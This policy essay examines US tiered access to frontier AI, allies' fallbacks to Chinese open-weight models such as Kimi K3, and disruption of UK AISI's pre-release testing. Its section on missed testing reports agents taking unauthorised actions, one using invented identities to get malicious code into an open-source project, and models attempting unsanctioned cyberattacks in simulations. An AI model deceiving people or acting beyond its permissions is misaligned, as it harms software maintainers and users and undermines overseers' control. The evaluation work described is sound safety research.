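The last column gives a very rough idea of q for an ally that needs AI for advanced cybersecurity. If a fallback costs 10 a year, it breaks even at a cutoff risk of 17 per cent when q is 0.6 and 67 per cent when q is 0.15. When q is 0, it is never worth buying. The share of steps completed is not the same as the share of economic value kept, but the range shows why a single estimate of q can mislead.

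For much ordinary work, q should be far higher. Woodward and Rogoyski note that sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which software to patch first often do not require a frontier model. A government could therefore do most of its routine work with K3 but lack the best tool against a sophisticated attacker.

The test may exaggerate the gap for ordinary customers, because the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public gets those models with the safeguards on. If the safeguards block a foreign security team's legitimate requests, the team might find K3 more useful than you would expect from its scores. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so K3's one complete attack does not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

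The trend during 2026 favoured open models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that a separate UK AISI analysis found the gap in cyber capability had shrunk that year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the change. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) says a Mozilla report also found open models gaining on cost, capability and adoption. Developers in both countries have released newer models since the K3 test, so its exact figures may be out of date.

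Few governments have built national models on Chinese ones so far. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose which model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. CNAS finds Chinese models in projects in Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, but none in a NATO country. American open models are politically easier to choose, but the best Chinese open models are now more capable.

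Keeping a copy of K3 is practical for almost any allied government. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of about 20 chips of the type used to train A.X K1. Serving a whole civil service would take many more chips, and the government would still need American ones to expand or replace the system. But neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off a copy the government already had.

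### How Beijing or Washington could close this route

Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own computers, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The risk for allies is that China will stop publishing weights with the next generation of models.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would treat the ways an ally might use Chinese AI differently:

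| What the ally uses | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights and technology already public | Exempt |
| Future open-source exports | Simplified licensing |
| A restricted model deployed overseas | Controlled |
| A model in China, through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |

The second row matters most for a fallback. Simplified licensing could be a formality, or it could let officials hold back the best models while approving weaker ones. AsiaOne reported that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and listed preventing misuse among its aims. But officials have also talked with Alibaba and other companies about restricting overseas access, which suggests they may hold some models back. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

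China has reasons to keep publishing open models, which win foreign users for its companies and weaken American leverage over third countries. It also has reasons to stop, particularly if its models catch up with the American ones or if someone uses them to attack Chinese targets. The draft lets Beijing change course later without deciding now.

Allies could also come under American pressure to avoid Chinese models. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on these models in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Little Tech Association wrote a letter opposing such restrictions on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, the French developer Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns with policymakers about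 Chinese open models.

The security concern is reasonable, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British–American test, and users can remove safeguards from any open model. But a ban on allied use would do little to stop criminals who had already downloaded the weights. It would also deprive allies of a fallback, after American policy had given them a reason to want one.

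Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawful copies of good models and the computers to run them, so that they do not depend on a download site staying open. This is cheap and should be the first step for any ally worried about a cutoff. The copies will still age, so a government would need to add newer models while it could, or accept that q would fall each year as the frontier advanced.

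### Do tiers drive allies away or keep them in?

Some evidence suggests that unreliable access drives allies away. In February 2026, four months before the cutoff, CNAS (2026) described many countries as hedging in case Washington changed its rules or used their dependence against them. The number of government-backed models trained from scratch has roughly doubled each year, which CNAS attributes to worry about losing foreign suppliers. About half of the projects added since January 2026 disclose no foreign partner, a higher share than before. Some may have undisclosed partners, but the trend fits Farrell and Newman's prediction.

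The opposing argument is that allies cannot escape American control, even if they object to it. Woodward and Rogoyski find no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to building frontier AI independently. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly deployed about $148 billion in AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024. Even so, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an agreement for a huge data-centre campus. If a country with that much money chose a closer partnership with the United States, countries with less are unlikely to manage without one.

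American companies also need foreign customers, which makes frequent cutoffs less likely. But the June order showed that the government can override the companies' commercial interests.

The evidence favours the first argument for fallbacks and the second for frontier models. Tiers or sudden cutoffs will probably lead allies to buy more domestic computing and keep more open models, because governments can afford both and do them quickly. They will probably not produce a European or Asian rival to the leading American companies within the next few years. For that to happen, EFAI's budget would have to grow many times over, or its researchers would have to find a much cheaper way to train capable models.

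That judgement could be wrong if progress at the frontier slows. Woodward and Rogoyski say growth in training computation may already be slowing, as power, money and data run short. Slower progress would give allies time to catch up, much as Europe had time to finish Galileo while GPS remained useful. If progress sped up instead, every fallback would become outdated sooner and allies would depend more on access.

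Washington could reduce allies' incentive to leave by making access more predictable. CNAS recommends this, and it would also follow from the model of Clayton and colleagues. In the illustrative figures, a promise that lowered an ally's estimate of the cutoff risk from 20 to 5 per cent would mean the expensive fallback was no longer worth its cost. The cheap one would still be worth its cost unless the estimate fell below 3 per cent, and one administration probably could not give that much assurance on behalf of the next.

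## How access tiers affect joint work on AI safety

American restrictions on AI also affect the people who check whether models are dangerous. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October it had reportedly dropped the request. This dispute is the most direct evidence so far on whether ranking allies harms joint work on safety, but early access for testers is only one of several things that tiers could affect:

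| What tiers could affect | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' access before release | Foreign testers get a model late or never | Fewer people handle a model before its safeguards are ready |
| Exchange of findings and incident reports | Testers without the model have little to exchange | Governments can offer access as a reward for reporting |
| Common standards | Excluded governments write their own | Every country in the top tier has to meet the same ones |
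| Willingness to accept limits | Governments suspect that safety rules are trade measures | Governments accept limits to get a better rank |
| Number of developers who must agree | Countries that are refused models build their own | A small group of developers can reach agreement more easily |

### What British testers used to get

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, and leading developers have since let it test models before release, although no law requires them to. UK AISI says it signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the two institutes together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

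By 2025 developers were giving the British testers much more than early access to their models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic provided Claude at several stages of development. The testers looked for ways around the protections, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences.

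In April 2026 Anthropic judged the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI was the only non-American body given access to judge the model's safety. The institute published an evaluation within a week. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

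### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only on 1 September 2026, without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

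In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so the models' danger alone does not explain why British testers got Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's 24 September report of the request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason, that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

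On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The White House did not immediately comment. Narayan said the next day that he was "very confident" UK AISI could test the latest models. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

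| Model | Release in 2026 | Early access for UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected American organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

The last row is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these three models, but neither company had confirmed the link when the article appeared.

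### What the testers missed

British testers had no access to Mythos 5.1 for at least the six weeks between its release and the reported reversal. The delay mattered because a developer can change a model's safeguards most easily before launch. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later test can still find problems. By then, however, customers are using the model.

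UK AISI also had a reason to want access to Mythos 5.1. Weeks earlier it had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent offered malicious code to a genuine open-source project, using invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Anthropic later ran its own simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. That would be a big improvement, though the rate would still be high, and UK AISI could not check the figure before launch.

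It is unclear whether UK AISI received Mythos 5.1 later, or whether American officials shared their own results with it in the meantime. The October reports are about permission to test in general and do not name any model the institute then received.

It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic's decision. Butcher writes that it did, but dates the instruction to September, and Anthropic released the model on September 1. An earlier instruction would fit the official's claim that there was a standing policy. Such a policy could also fit the British test of Astra if American officials had finished their own review first.

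### Was the delay justified?

The official reason justifies a short delay. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and the versions testers receive may have no guardrails. But British officials also have systems to protect, and Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. If the United States always gets access first, its allies start fixing their own systems later.

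Another reason may have been American officials' concern about British containment. The unauthorised actions happened during UK AISI's own test, which it ran with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, and on 1 October the institute published an account of how it had made its testing more secure. Such a concern would have been reasonable, but the official quoted by Politico did not mention it, and it would not explain why the same testers received Astra in September.

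The British government avoided criticising Anthropic or Washington in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Privately, officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, and some in Britain worried that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

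Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, said any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". He argued that the US government increasingly regards America's lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI, the American testing body. If so, excluding the British testers also leaves the United States with less information about its own models.

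The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain was already considering this. In July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A legal duty would help if a developer did not want to cooperate. It would help less if American law forbade the developer to share the model, because the developer would then probably not sell it in Britain.

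### Cooperation that continued

On 23 July, about three weeks after the June export controls ended, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. The test shows that the two governments could still work together at short notice. It is weak evidence that Washington would share an unreleased American model, because anyone could download K3 and neither government needed the other's permission to test it.

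UK AISI also kept publishing unflattering results about American models. On 28 September, while the White House request was still in effect, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. Its list of publications suggests that the exchange of findings was disrupted less than early access was, at least for models the testers already had.

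Other governments had less access to start with. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then, the model had been out for about three months and Anthropic had launched its successor. Testers were therefore in something like tiers of their own, with the Americans first, the British usually close behind and the EU further behind.

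The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its ten members set up in November 2024, also kept working. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2025 they agreed to keep cooperating even though their governments' policies were diverging, but some members blocked a change of name, according to Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

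The network mostly works on testing methods. In July 2025 members published a joint testing exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from every member except the United States. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

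CAISI has stayed involved. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, the US standards agency NIST (2026), said it would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as sound measurement. The members could carry on after the June cutoff partly because they can agree on a method without anyone handing over a model. But an institute that cannot get the model cannot apply the method to it, and has to rely on the developer's claims or on whatever American officials will tell it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls information about models' capabilities critical for regulators and officials.

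In April 2026 Liz Kendall, as Technology Secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). UK AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day Washington lifted its export controls. Kendall's plan was not a response to the cutoff, which came later, but these partners can share test results and staff with Britain even when Washington restricts a model.

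### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

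OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The US government therefore remains free to ask Anthropic to exclude foreign testers, even though the company has promised outside testing. Because the promise applies only "where appropriate", Anthropic could probably comply without breaking it.

The incident alerts under the Paris Call may be more useful, because a developer can warn other governments about a failure without giving them the model. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the US government doesn't share those reports with allies, the Paris Call alerts could give them some of the same information.

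On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus. Butcher notes that Trump wants American developers largely to police themselves, so the compact's provisions on independent checks could be weak. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This may make the talks easier, but Britain will begin them without its own legal duty to test.

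### Do export quarrels spread?

The 1980s offer some reassurance that a dispute over export controls need not disrupt allies' other security cooperation. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless arms talks with the Soviet Union succeeded. In the summer of 1982, Britain and France told companies to defy the American pipeline sanctions. That quarrel did not spread to the missile plan, although the plan was an obvious target because hundreds of thousands of Europeans were marching against it.

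The deployments went ahead anyway. In January 1983 the French president, François Mitterrand, spoke in favour of them in the West German parliament. The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November. The West German parliament approved deployment on 22 November, and the first Pershing II missiles arrived the next day. The Netherlands put off its decision until 1985, mainly because of opposition at home.

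This is only modest evidence that governments can keep such disputes separate. They had agreed on the missiles two years before the sanctions began, and several of them wanted the weapons for their own protection. Reagan had lifted the sanctions a year before the first missiles arrived. If he had still been penalising British and French companies in November 1983, the parliamentary debates might have been harder.

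The comparison is even weaker for AI. NATO did not need gas compressors to deploy missiles, so the allies could cooperate on the missiles while quarreling over the compressors. But a British tester cannot evaluate Mythos 5.1 without access to it, so restricting the model stops the joint work directly, even if the two governments remain on excellent terms.

Nuclear cooperation after 1946 is a closer match. The McMahon Act stopped most joint British and American work on nuclear weapons until 1958, but the two countries still helped to found NATO and worked closely on much else. Similarly, restrictions on AI will probably do the most damage to joint work that needs the restricted model, and much less to work on standards, incidents or open models.

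### Fewer developers or more

The first argument for limiting frontier models to a few developers and countries is the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said in October that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Every additional site that stores the weights gives thieves another target, and restricting access gives countries that want it a reason to improve their security. But British testers can use a model on its developer's servers without a copy of the weights, so Irving's warning is a better argument for securing American laboratories than for excluding British testers.

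A small group can also agree on limits more easily, and is more likely to keep to them. Suppose each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreed limit in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 86 per cent with three developers and 60 per cent with ten. In reality, one breach would probably encourage others.

Tiers could increase the number of frontier developers if excluded allies built their own models, but few allies can afford to do so soon. Open-weight models are the more immediate problem. UK AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open models, matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Restricting a closed model to a few users therefore gives defenders only some months to prepare before open models have similar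 cyber abilities, though that time may be worth having.

Access tiers also make allies suspicious of each other's motives. In June Washington gave a safety reason for cutting off foreigners, then restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. In September an official said British testers had to wait partly because the developers were American. An ally could reasonably conclude that safety was a pretext for commercial advantage. Some Americans are similarly suspicious of Britain. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that the British might get software earlier if their country were not "the global leader in censorship". If safety rules come to look like trade tactics, governments will find it harder to accept even the sensible ones.

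Tiers need not have this effect. If Washington published its security requirements and applied them to American and foreign organisations alike, a government that was refused access could see what to fix. Countries would also have a reason to adopt protections that make everyone safer. The administration has so far kept its access criteria secret, so allies have had little chance to earn a better rank through safety work.

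### Access in return for safety commitments

The essay on export-grade AI in Chicago Policy Review proposed more predictable access for allies that meet common security standards and report incidents. A fuller version of this exchange would also require joint testing. How many of these conditions an ally would accept depends on what it would lose without access.

In the earlier illustration, a country without a fallback lost 100 in a year-long cutoff. If a guarantee from Washington lowered the yearly risk of a cutoff from 20 to 5 per cent, it would be worth 0.15 × 100, or 15 a year. The country should accept safety obligations that cost it less than that.

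| The country's alternative | Loss in a year without access | Value of the guarantee to a country that has access | Value of access to a country now excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Fallback | 30 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Near-frontier independence | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the newly admitted country faces no further risk of a cutoff. On these figures, Washington could ask much more of a country it was admitting than of one it was only reassuring, and it could ask for less once countries had built fallbacks. Unreliable access therefore harms safety later, because it encourages allies to build fallbacks that make later guarantees less valuable to them. The figures exclude the direct benefits of safety work, which an ally might want to do anyway.

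The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, rests on a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons agree not to make them and to accept inspections in return for promised help with civil nuclear technology. Suppliers have sometimes struggled to enforce such conditions after delivery. India, which never joined, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, and Canada could not take the reactor back.

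Hosted AI makes enforcement much easier for the supplier. If an ally hid an incident or passed its access to someone else, Washington could have the developer cut off that access the same day. The ally has no comparable remedy if Washington breaks its commitments. Britain could threaten to stop sharing its test results, which would hurt the United States somewhat if Brundage is right about UK AISI's capacity, but most allies have less to withhold.

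In 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models, but that did not prevent the White House request two years later. The institutes could not firmly guarantee access, and neither could the developers, since the government can override them. A reliable agreement would need at least the White House's commitment, and preferably a law that limits when a later president can withdraw access.

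CEPA reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Washington would probably accept a US-led scheme more readily than a British-led one, and it could spare developers from meeting several sets of rules. But allies would gain little independent assurance if American officials both wrote the standards and did all the testing.

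A narrower agreement could cover testers alone. Washington could still restrict ordinary customers, but allied institutes that met agreed security standards would get each new model within a fixed time. American officials could still get it first, but if they raised no specific objection within, say, ten days, the developer could share the model without waiting for approval. US law offered some countries similar automatic approvals in the 1980s. Automatic approval matters because American officials often missed CoCom's ordinary deadlines.
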